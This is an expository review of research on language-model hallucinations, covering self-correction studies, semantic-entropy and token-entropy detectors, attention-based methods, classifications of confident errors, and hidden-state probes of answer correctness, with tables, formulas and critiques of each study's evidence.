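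Many of the errors occurred because the models answered before working through the question. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, errors on the senator questions disappeared, and the average error rate fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. Snowballing continued among the remaining errors. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 contained a claim that the model rejected in a new session.

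### Revising an answer without help

A model may fail to correct a wrong answer because it doesn't check the answer, checks but misses the error, or finds the error but can't produce a better answer. Asking the model to review its answer addresses only the first problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. The models received no outside information and could repeat the process once.

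The researchers compared this with a method from earlier studies, which used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Model | First answer | After two unaided revisions | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| | GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
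| CommonSenseQA (everyday reasoning) | GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| | GPT-4 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| HotpotQA (facts, without documents) | GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Every score fell when the models revised their answers without help. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one more often than it fixed a wrong one. Different review prompts didn't help GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 either. The result on factual questions is the least certain, because HotpotQA had only 100 questions and GPT-4 got six fewer right after revising.

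Revision looked useful because the answer key prevented any correct answer from being changed. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that picked at random from the untried ones would fix half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers in two rounds. It would reach about 88% accuracy, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%. Most of the apparent self-correction could therefore have come from using the answer key.

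Huang and colleagues conclude that the basic problem is judging whether an answer is correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) supports this with separate tests of finding mistakes and correcting them. GPT-4 was best at finding mistakes in written-out reasoning, at 53% accuracy, but models could correct mistakes when told where they were. The paper does not settle whether models find it harder to judge their own reasoning than another model's.

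A model that finds an arithmetic error can redo the calculation, but it cannot correct a factual error by review if its training data never contained the fact. If the data never gave Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, the best the model can do is withdraw its answer.

### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

In one test, a model received a question asking what 1 + 1 is, followed by the sentence "The answer is 3." The model explained that the sum is 2 when that sentence was in the user's message, but when it was at the start of the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

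Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used such pairs to separate a failure to check from a lack of knowledge. The question and the error are identical in both versions, so a model that reaches the right answer in one version has whatever knowledge it needs. Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

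For example, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's text and 21% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors were mostly mathematical and ranged from simple slips to faulty solutions that models had actually produced. A separate test on logic and tracking objects gave a similar figure of 62.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

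Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word doesn't indicate where the mistake is or what the right answer is, so the models must often have been able to find and correct the error but had not started checking for it. Tsui also found a corresponding difference in hidden states between the two versions.

The benchmark doesn't show that "Wait" would improve ordinary answers, because every case in it contains an error and a model can only gain by reconsidering. In normal use most answers may already be right, and Huang and colleagues found that models reviewing their answers spoiled more than they corrected.

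The planted errors were also mostly ones the models would not have made themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made on their own, in mathematics and in factual answers, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have had the knowledge to correct more, because a model might still fail to check a user's text, but the result suggests that a failure to check explains far fewer natural errors than planted ones. Zhang and colleagues got much higher figures for natural errors, probably because their questions led models to answer too early and their follow-up questions asked directly about the false claim.

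Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which usually show a polished answer and rarely show someone correcting their own mistake. In the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction. In two sets of text written by reasoning models, the median number of such words was 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76% on a mathematical test, even though nearly all the examples were about other subjects.

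### Reasoning models

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. One, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, recovered from 91.6% of planted errors in its own school maths solutions and 88.9% of those in the user's text. Much of the reasoning models' advantage seems to come from their habit of checking. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, averaged 56.7% on errors in its own text, but 90.2% with "Wait" added, close to DeepSeek-R1's average of 90.8%.

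The 2023 finding that self-correction makes answers worse may therefore not hold for current reasoning models, and needs to be tested on them again. But the evidence that these models correct themselves better comes mainly from mathematics, where a model can recalculate a result and compare the two. A model can't recalculate a birthday it has invented, so rereading the answer gives it nothing to compare the date with. A reasoning model could still notice that it has no basis for the date and decline to answer, but Tsui's benchmark doesn't measure this.

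Reasoning may also make a model's confidence harder to interpret. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains calibration by assuming that the model can represent how likely each final answer is from the question alone. A model that reasons well may reach an answer it could not have predicted at the start, in which case the explanation does not apply.

### Judging a question before answering it

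A model that could predict its own failures could catch a wrong answer before writing it. To do this, its output must, among other things, reflect how much it has stored about a subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on the diaries of invented people, with one to eight entries each, and then asked for all of one person's entries. The smallest models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or making up extra ones. With enough weights and training data, models began to recall the right number.

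Prato and colleagues take this as a sign that the models know the extent of their knowledge. But the models may only have learned when to stop, since the training data included complete lists for 90% of the diarists and so gave them a lot of practice. Stopping at the right entry is useful, but it is not the same as judging whether an answer is correct.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose explicitly, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. They tested six Qwen3 and OLMo2 models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights. To find out what each model could do, they sampled five answers to each question. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

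Each model's choices were scored by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for attempting and for passing on, so a model can't do well by always making the more common choice. With prompting alone, the six models averaged 0.58 on mathematics and 0.48 on science. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices, they averaged 0.82 and 0.64.

Training a model to judge its own ability can also change that ability. Models fine-tuned to output only the correct choice kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning left performance almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on choices with written reasons reduced performance less, but the models could still choose poorly. One Qwen3-4B model trained this way chose correctly on 79.0% of maths problems. It could solve 81.8% of them, so it would have done better by attempting every one. The version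 trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

None of these tests isolates factual recall. The science questions cover biology, chemistry, health and physics, and mix remembered facts with calculation, so the smaller gain there is only weak evidence that facts are harder to judge in advance. Special training was not essential either. On the maths problems, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.80, and a method that checked whether five sampled answers agreed scored 0.78, though the model had to write all five.

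## What disagreement and uncertainty reveal about errors

A model with no information about someone's birthday will tend to give a different date each time it is asked. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so at least two were wrong. Some detectors use this effect by sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they disagree, without asking the model whether its answer is true.

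*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied the idea to whole passages. The method samples further responses to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original passage against them. A sentence with little support in the samples is more likely to be a hallucination. The method needs no reference works and no access to the model's weights or probabilities. In one version, a language model judges whether each sample supports each sentence. This version worked best in a test on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, but checking ten sentences against five samples takes 50 further calls to a model.

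### Semantic entropy

Comparing the wording of answers overstates disagreement, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" differ as text but mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement between meanings instead. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
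2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. GPT-3.5 makes these judgements, and it only has to compare a new answer with one member of each existing group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the probability is spread among them.

The formula is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the sampled answers in group c, scaled so that all the groups add up to 1. If the developer doesn't publish token probabilities, P(c) can simply be the fraction of the ten answers that fall in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version worked about as well.

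Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | P(c) | −P(c) ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "Sydney is the capital" (1) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.70. The lowest possible value is 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, and the highest is ln 10, or 2.30, when no two do. A system that declined to answer whenever the entropy exceeded 0.5, for example, would decline here even though the most common answer is right, so high entropy suggests an error but does not prove one.

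Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions without supporting documents. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without this grouping scored 0.691. P(True), the model's estimate of whether its answer is true, scored 0.698, even though the prompt included up to 20 examples with correct true-or-false labels.

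Long answers have to be split into separate claims before they are compared, because two biographies of the same person may agree on some facts and differ on others. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured how closely these agreed with one another and with the claim. Low agreement predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models hold more information about the limits of their knowledge than earlier work suggested. But in these tests an outside program compared the samples, so the results don't show that a model uses this information when it answers.

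Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

### Ten identical wrong answers

If all ten samples name Sydney, they form one group with a probability of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten named Canberra. More samples would not help if the model gives almost all its probability to the same wrong answer.

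Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling. They call these errors confabulations. In their example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception.

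They also argue that arbitrary errors make up a large share of all errors. Their evidence is that semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on hidden states, even though the classifier could in principle detect consistent errors too. This evidence is weak because the classifier learned from only 400 examples per dataset and may have been a poor detector.

Sampling ten answers is also slow, and a cheaper method uses the model's uncertainty while it writes a single answer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, apply the entropy formula to the distribution over possible next tokens. They combine the average and the maximum over the answer:

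CES = √(F(average) × F(maximum))

F(z) is the fraction of tokens in a set of good answers whose entropy is at most z. If an answer's average token entropy is higher than the entropy of 70% of those tokens, and its maximum is higher than that of 95%, its score is √(0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.82. Across eight sets of questions and ten models, there was no statistically significant difference in performance between this score and methods that sample several answers.

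This method can also miss false answers that the model writes with high probability at every token. Villani and colleagues prove that its detection rate approaches 100% as answers get longer, but the proof assumes that hallucinated answers have higher token entropy than good ones, which isn't true of these answers.

### Errors about documents and errors about facts

Most tests of these methods ask factual questions without supplying documents. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 measures of uncertainty on tasks with and without documents. It uses RAGTruth, whose answers are based on supplied documents, for intrinsic errors, and three HalluLens tasks for extrinsic errors: short factual questions, long factual answers and questions about invented things. The table gives the AUROC for six of the measures,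 averaged over Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models.

| Measure | Documents | Short facts | Long answers | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Average probability per token | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
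| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Semantic entropy was moderately useful for detecting errors on short factual questions, but it did worse than guessing on tasks involving documents. One likely reason is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time when a strong memory overrides the document, whereas its answers tend to vary when it lacks the fact.

The test also put semantic entropy at a disadvantage in two other ways. Answers in RAGTruth average 194 tokens, and two summaries of that length rarely entail each other even when both are accurate. Farquhar and colleagues split long answers into claims for this reason, whereas Agnimo and colleagues compared whole answers. The human labels also applied to RAGTruth's original answers, while semantic entropy measured disagreement between new samples.

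Answer length explains much of the success of the methods that worked on documents. Counting tokens scored as well as AttentionScore, which adds up a quantity computed from attention weights at each token. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers containing a hallucination rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth. The probability of a whole answer also partly measures length, because it falls with every added token. Averaging the probability per token removes most of that effect, and doing so lowered the score on documents from 0.64 to 0.44. Among answers of similar length, whole-answer probability still worked for Mistral, so length isn't the whole explanation. For both Llama models, the same comparison showed it doing little better than guessing or worse.

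No measure worked well everywhere. The ranking of the measures changed almost completely when the task changed, with an average correlation of 0.09 to 0.13. The ranking was more stable when only the model changed, with an average correlation of 0.30 to 0.71.

RAGTruth's annotators marked whether each error conflicted with the document or added something unsupported, and the measures ranked very similarly on both kinds. The difference between tasks may therefore depend more on the length of the answers and the presence of a document than on the type of hallucination.

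All three models date from 2023, and they made so many errors that some results rest on few correct answers. Llama 2 7B, for example, accepted 1,928 of the 2,000 invented things as real, leaving only 72 correct refusals for comparison.

### Attention as a signal

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) argue more strongly for matching the detection signal to the type of hallucination. They tested six open models and found that semantic entropy detected extrinsic errors best, while attention-based methods did better on intrinsic ones.

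They started from RAUQ, an existing method based on the observation that certain heads pay less attention to the previous token when a model is going wrong. RAUQ calculates a confidence c for each token t:

c(t) = α p(t) + (1 − α) a(t) c(t−1)

p(t) is the token's probability, a(t) is its attention weight on the previous token, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5, the token's probability is 0.6, the previous token's confidence was 0.8 and the attention weight is 0.5. The token's confidence c is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50. If the attention weight falls to 0.1, the confidence drops to 0.34. Each layer's uncertainty is the average of −ln c over the answer, and RAUQ uses the highest value among the layers.

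Hajji and colleagues replaced a(t) with the average attention to all input tokens, reasoning that a model that ignores the document is more likely to contradict it. They report detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves, where the right response is to say that the question has no clear answer. The new version had an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.469 for semantic entropy.

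The gap is large, but attention to the document probably doesn't explain it. RAUQ's original version, which uses only attention to the previous token, scored 0.709. A head's attention weights also add up to 1, so the average over a 200-token passage can't exceed 0.005. In the example above, that would add at most 0.002 to the confidence. The new score must therefore depend almost entirely on token probabilities, yet perplexity, which uses only those, scored 0.504. Length could explain some of the difference. If the first token's confidence is its probability, the formula roughly halves the confidence of every later token when α is 0.5, so very short answers look more certain.

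The researchers also chose α to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks they reported, which favours their method. The original RAUQ scored only 0.44 on RAGTruth in Agnimo and colleagues' tests.

The intrinsic tests were also mixed. One used passages that conflict with real-world facts, which directly tests whether a model contradicts its source. Another used questions that the passage doesn't answer, where an invented answer is unsupported rather than contradictory.

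Both studies support using disagreement between samples to detect errors on short factual questions, though this method will miss many errors. The evidence for using attention to detect contradictions is much weaker. The better evidence for attention comes from Sun, Zang and colleagues, whose detector used it as one of two scores and reached 0.75 on Llama 2 7B's answers in RAGTruth.

### Confident errors and admissions of ignorance

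An error rate can count replies such as "I don't know" together with false answers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only confident false answers should count as hallucinations, because admitting uncertainty warns the reader. They reviewed 91 papers on hallucination in text and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one wanted to separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so.

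Kim and colleagues then divide confident errors by whether the model can give the right answer under other conditions. They ask the question again in different words, with different instructions and with different decoding settings, without adding any hints. If the model answered the original question correctly, there is no error to classify. Otherwise, the question gets one of three labels:

| Label | Rule | Example |
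|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one version gets the right answer. | The model answers "Sydney" at first, but "Canberra" after a rephrasing. |
| Expressed uncertainty | No version gets the right answer, and at least one gets an expression of uncertainty. | The model gives wrong birthdays, but one version gets "I don't know". |
| Confabulation | Every version gets a wrong answer without any expression of uncertainty. | The model gives a wrong birthday every time. |

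The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently from Farquhar and colleagues. The changing answers about sotorasib are confabulations in Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 paper, but Kim and colleagues' scheme classes them as semantic illusions because some of them are right. A misconception that a model repeats under every phrasing is a confabulation only in Kim and colleagues' scheme.

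The researchers labelled questions from two factual question sets for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used 30 paraphrases, three instructions to give only an answer, and five decoding settings. A second scheme added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With ten paraphrases, this instruction cut confabulations from 36% of the errors to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions barely changed, going from 62% to 64%.

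They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, including *SelfCheckGPT*. The methods received only the original question. The table gives the average results for the seven methods that estimate uncertainty.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels without the invitation** | | | |
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
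| Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Flagged errors corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| **Labels with the invitation** | | | |
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination. They conclude that a detector can look good largely by flagging cases where the model already expresses uncertainty. They found the same tendency across the wider set of methods.

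Correction worked much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. This is consistent with the model lacking the fact, though the supplied knowledge usually failed to help.

Individual methods varied widely. The standard deviation of the hallucination scores was about 0.2 or more for every label, larger than most differences between labels. The share of confabulations missed under the second scheme had a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

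### What the labels can establish

The finding about expressed uncertainty is less damaging to the detectors than it sounds, because the label "expressed uncertainty" describes a question across all its versions. A question can get this label even if the model answers the original version with a confident falsehood and says "I don't know" to only one other version.

This must have happened often in the second scheme. Without the invitation, only 2% of errors had this label. The invitation added 30 percentage points, nearly all from confabulations, and in those cases the model had answered the original question confidently and wrongly. A user given such an answer would want a detector to flag it. The results without the invitation support Kim and colleagues' criticism better, but they rest on very few cases of expressed uncertainty.

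The opposite problem can occur with semantic illusions. If a model says "I don't know" to the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, the question counts as a semantic illusion under the rules, and therefore as a hallucination, even though the model told the user nothing false.

The labels also depend on which paraphrases of a question the researchers try. Kim and colleagues note that adding paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because one right answer is enough to make an error a semantic illusion. The confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the model cannot produce the right answer. In their tests, the labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases, which is the number they recommend.

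One right answer is also weak evidence of knowledge. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 450 combinations. A model that guessed a birthday at random each time would have a 71% chance of giving the right date at least once, and the question would then count as a semantic illusion. Real answers are not independent guesses, and a lucky hit is much less likely with ten paraphrases. But for the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%, so some of these cases could be lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't give away the answer, but this doesn't rule out luck.

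The study also compared types of signal. Uncertainty expressed in words was best for detecting expressed uncertainty and worst for confabulations. Signals from inside the model were the best uncertainty signals for confabulations, and methods based on agreement between samples corrected more semantic illusions than the other types did. These comparisons rest on two to four methods per group, and some methods belong to more than one group, but they suggest that internal signals may help when a model repeats the same confident error and its output shows little sign of doubt.

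### High certainty despite knowing the answer

Some confident errors concern facts that a model can reliably recall. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with up to 27 billion weights. To check that a model knew a fact, they first asked the question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, and kept it only if all six answers were right.

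They then placed the question after a short text unrelated to the answer. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The model now gave wrong answers to some questions it had answered correctly six times.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most probable token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Training as an assistant made the problem worse. About 20% of the pre-trained Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the assistant version's errors had a first-token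 probability of at least 0.9.

Any imperfect threshold will leave some errors on the wrong side, so these figures alone don't establish a distinct kind of error. Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors with both texts. For the pre-trained Mistral on trivia questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, 28% of the questions that produced such an error with at least one text did so with both. Random selections of the same size from its errors overlapped by 5%, so the high-certainty errors were not just noise.

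The story about Alice and Bob is flawed because it describes Alice as the smarter of the two and has Bob answer the questions, so a model could answer wrongly because it is playing a weaker student. The child's request for help has no such role, and it also produced high-certainty errors. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), averaged results over seven realistic settings and found that 9% to 43% of errors on known facts were highly certain, depending on the model and the measure.

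Methods that abstain when the model is uncertain left many of these errors in place, and the method that measured the diversity of sampled answers did worst. Sampling again from the same prompt often produces the same error. Asking the question without the added text would expose the error, because the model had already answered correctly all six times without that text. A program without the reference answer couldn't tell which of the two replies was correct, but their disagreement would justify a warning.

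## What hidden states reveal about whether an answer is true

Comparing several samples can't expose an error that a model repeats every time, so researchers have also trained probes to predict from hidden states whether an answer is right. These probes often work well on questions like those in their training data, but what they detect is harder to establish. A high score could mean that the answer is true, or only that the model retrieved some information about the subject or would label the answer correct if asked.

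### Building a correctness probe

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had models answer thousands of questions in their own words, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" A program labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer, such as "Hartford", and the researchers left out refusals. They then trained a simple probe to predict these labels from the hidden states at a chosen layer and token, and tested it on new answers. A stricter test uses new answers on a different topic.

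What a probe can learn depends on the label it is trained to predict. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains one probe to predict whether a program works and another to predict whether the model's verdict on that program is right. A probe can also use something that only correlates with correctness. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model would solve a programming task before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.88 on 444 tasks. The length of the task description alone gave an AUROC of 0.66, so part of the probe's success could come from detecting long tasks.

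### True and false statements

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gave an early argument that hidden states should contain information about truth. A model has to predict what comes next, which depends partly on whether the previous sentence was true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a remark that people once believed this is more likely.

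Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling sentence patterns from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with another element's number makes it false. They ran the sentences through two models, trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from the hidden states for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Asking OPT directly whether a sentence was true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%.

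The classifier also distinguished true sentences from false ones better than sentence probability did. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", partly because the false sentence is shorter and more common. The classifier gave the false sentence a score of 0.03 and the true one 0.62.

The classifier was much less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, scoring between 56% and 64% depending on the layer. About half of these sentences were true, but the classifier labelled about 70% as true. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may have accepted anything plausible. Using some of the sentences to set a stricter threshold raised accuracy on the rest to 71% at the best layer. GPT-4 was 84% accurate when asked whether each sentence was true.

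The training sentences may explain the drop. Swapping atomic numbers usually produces an unlikely sentence, so a classifier could do well by detecting unlikely combinations. OPT generated its own sentences by greedy decoding, so it assigned even the false ones a high probability. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same kind of classifier on altered versions of true and false statements, and similarly argues that these signals depend on superficial resemblance.

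### Right answers that the model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues tested probes on models' free-form answers, using two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found the signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence. The table gives the AUROC for the assistant version of Mistral on trivia, on working out which of two people a pronoun refers to, and on mathematics.

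| Method | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) for the extracted answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Lowest logit among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe's advantage on trivia depends on the model's training. For the pre-trained Mistral, the lowest token probability in the answer predicted correctness about as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.84. For the assistant version, the AUROC of the lowest token probability fell to 0.74, while the probe's was 0.85. Assistant training made token probability a poorer guide to correctness without removing the information from the hidden states.

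Probes also worked when the prompt contained documents, but less well. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the four models' probes scored 0.80 to 0.85 without the documents and 0.74 to 0.77 with them. Some of the errors made with documents will be intrinsic hallucinations, but the labels show only whether the final answer was right.

Orgad and colleagues tested transfer by training a probe on each of ten datasets and applying it to the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but each score was the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked wrong answers above right ones, with an AUROC of 0.35, would score 0.65. Even with this generous scoring, probes on new datasets rarely beat a simple measure based on the output logits. The probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues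 conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether a probe could find right answers that the model seldom gave. They sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one with the highest probe score. This helped little on questions the model usually answered correctly. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model usually gave one particular wrong answer but was occasionally right, or where it wavered between a right and a wrong answer. They infer that a model can encode the right answer and still repeatedly generate a wrong one.

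Some of this improvement follows from how the study grouped the questions. If 20 of the 30 answers are "Sydney" and 10 are "Canberra", the most common answer is wrong, but picking at random would be right a third of the time, so random choice, which the study also tested, is the fairer comparison. The method also needs at least one correct sample, so it can't supply a fact the model never produces.

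Errors that a model repeats were also the hardest type to detect. In a separate trivia test, probes detected questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where at least half the samples gave the same wrong answer.

### Errors that come from strong associations

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but many texts mention him together with Chicago. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" may be using a real association from its training data. If it completes the same sentence about Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, with "Portland", it may have stored nothing about her.

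In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025, revised 2026), Cheang, Chan and colleagues call "Chicago" an associated hallucination and "Portland" an unassociated one. They argue that associated errors arise through the same process as correct recall, so the hidden states for associated errors and correct answers should look much the same. (They also mistakenly give "Chicago" as the correct answer to where Obama studied; he taught there.)

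The experiments used 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and two pre-trained models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention from the words naming the person and measured how much the distribution over next tokens changed. If the answer depends on what the model has stored about the person, blocking should change the distribution a lot.

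They measured the change by Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the original distribution P, the distribution Q after blocking, and their average M, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) ln[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) ln[Q(w)/M(w)]

where each sum runs over all tokens w. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is 0.19. If it lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.50 to 0.45, the divergence is about 0.001. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for the model's correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

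LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated errors were more common for well-known people, making up 1% of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% of answers about those with the most. Unassociated errors were still more common even for the most popular subjects, at 34%.

As the researchers predicted, hidden states were more alike among unassociated errors than among correct answers or associated errors. By layer 25, the last-token states had an average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely vectors point in the same direction, of about 0.5 among unassociated errors, compared with about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors. When the model had little information about the person, the states stayed closer to a common pattern set by the wording of the question.

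Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to tell correct answers from each type of error. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
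| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

In the page-views row, the number of people who read someone's Wikipedia page separated correct answers from unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, although it does not measure whether a particular answer is true. A probe could therefore reach a high AUROC on ordinary factual questions mainly by detecting whether the model has stored much about the subject. If most of a model's errors concern obscure people, such a probe will appear to detect truth.

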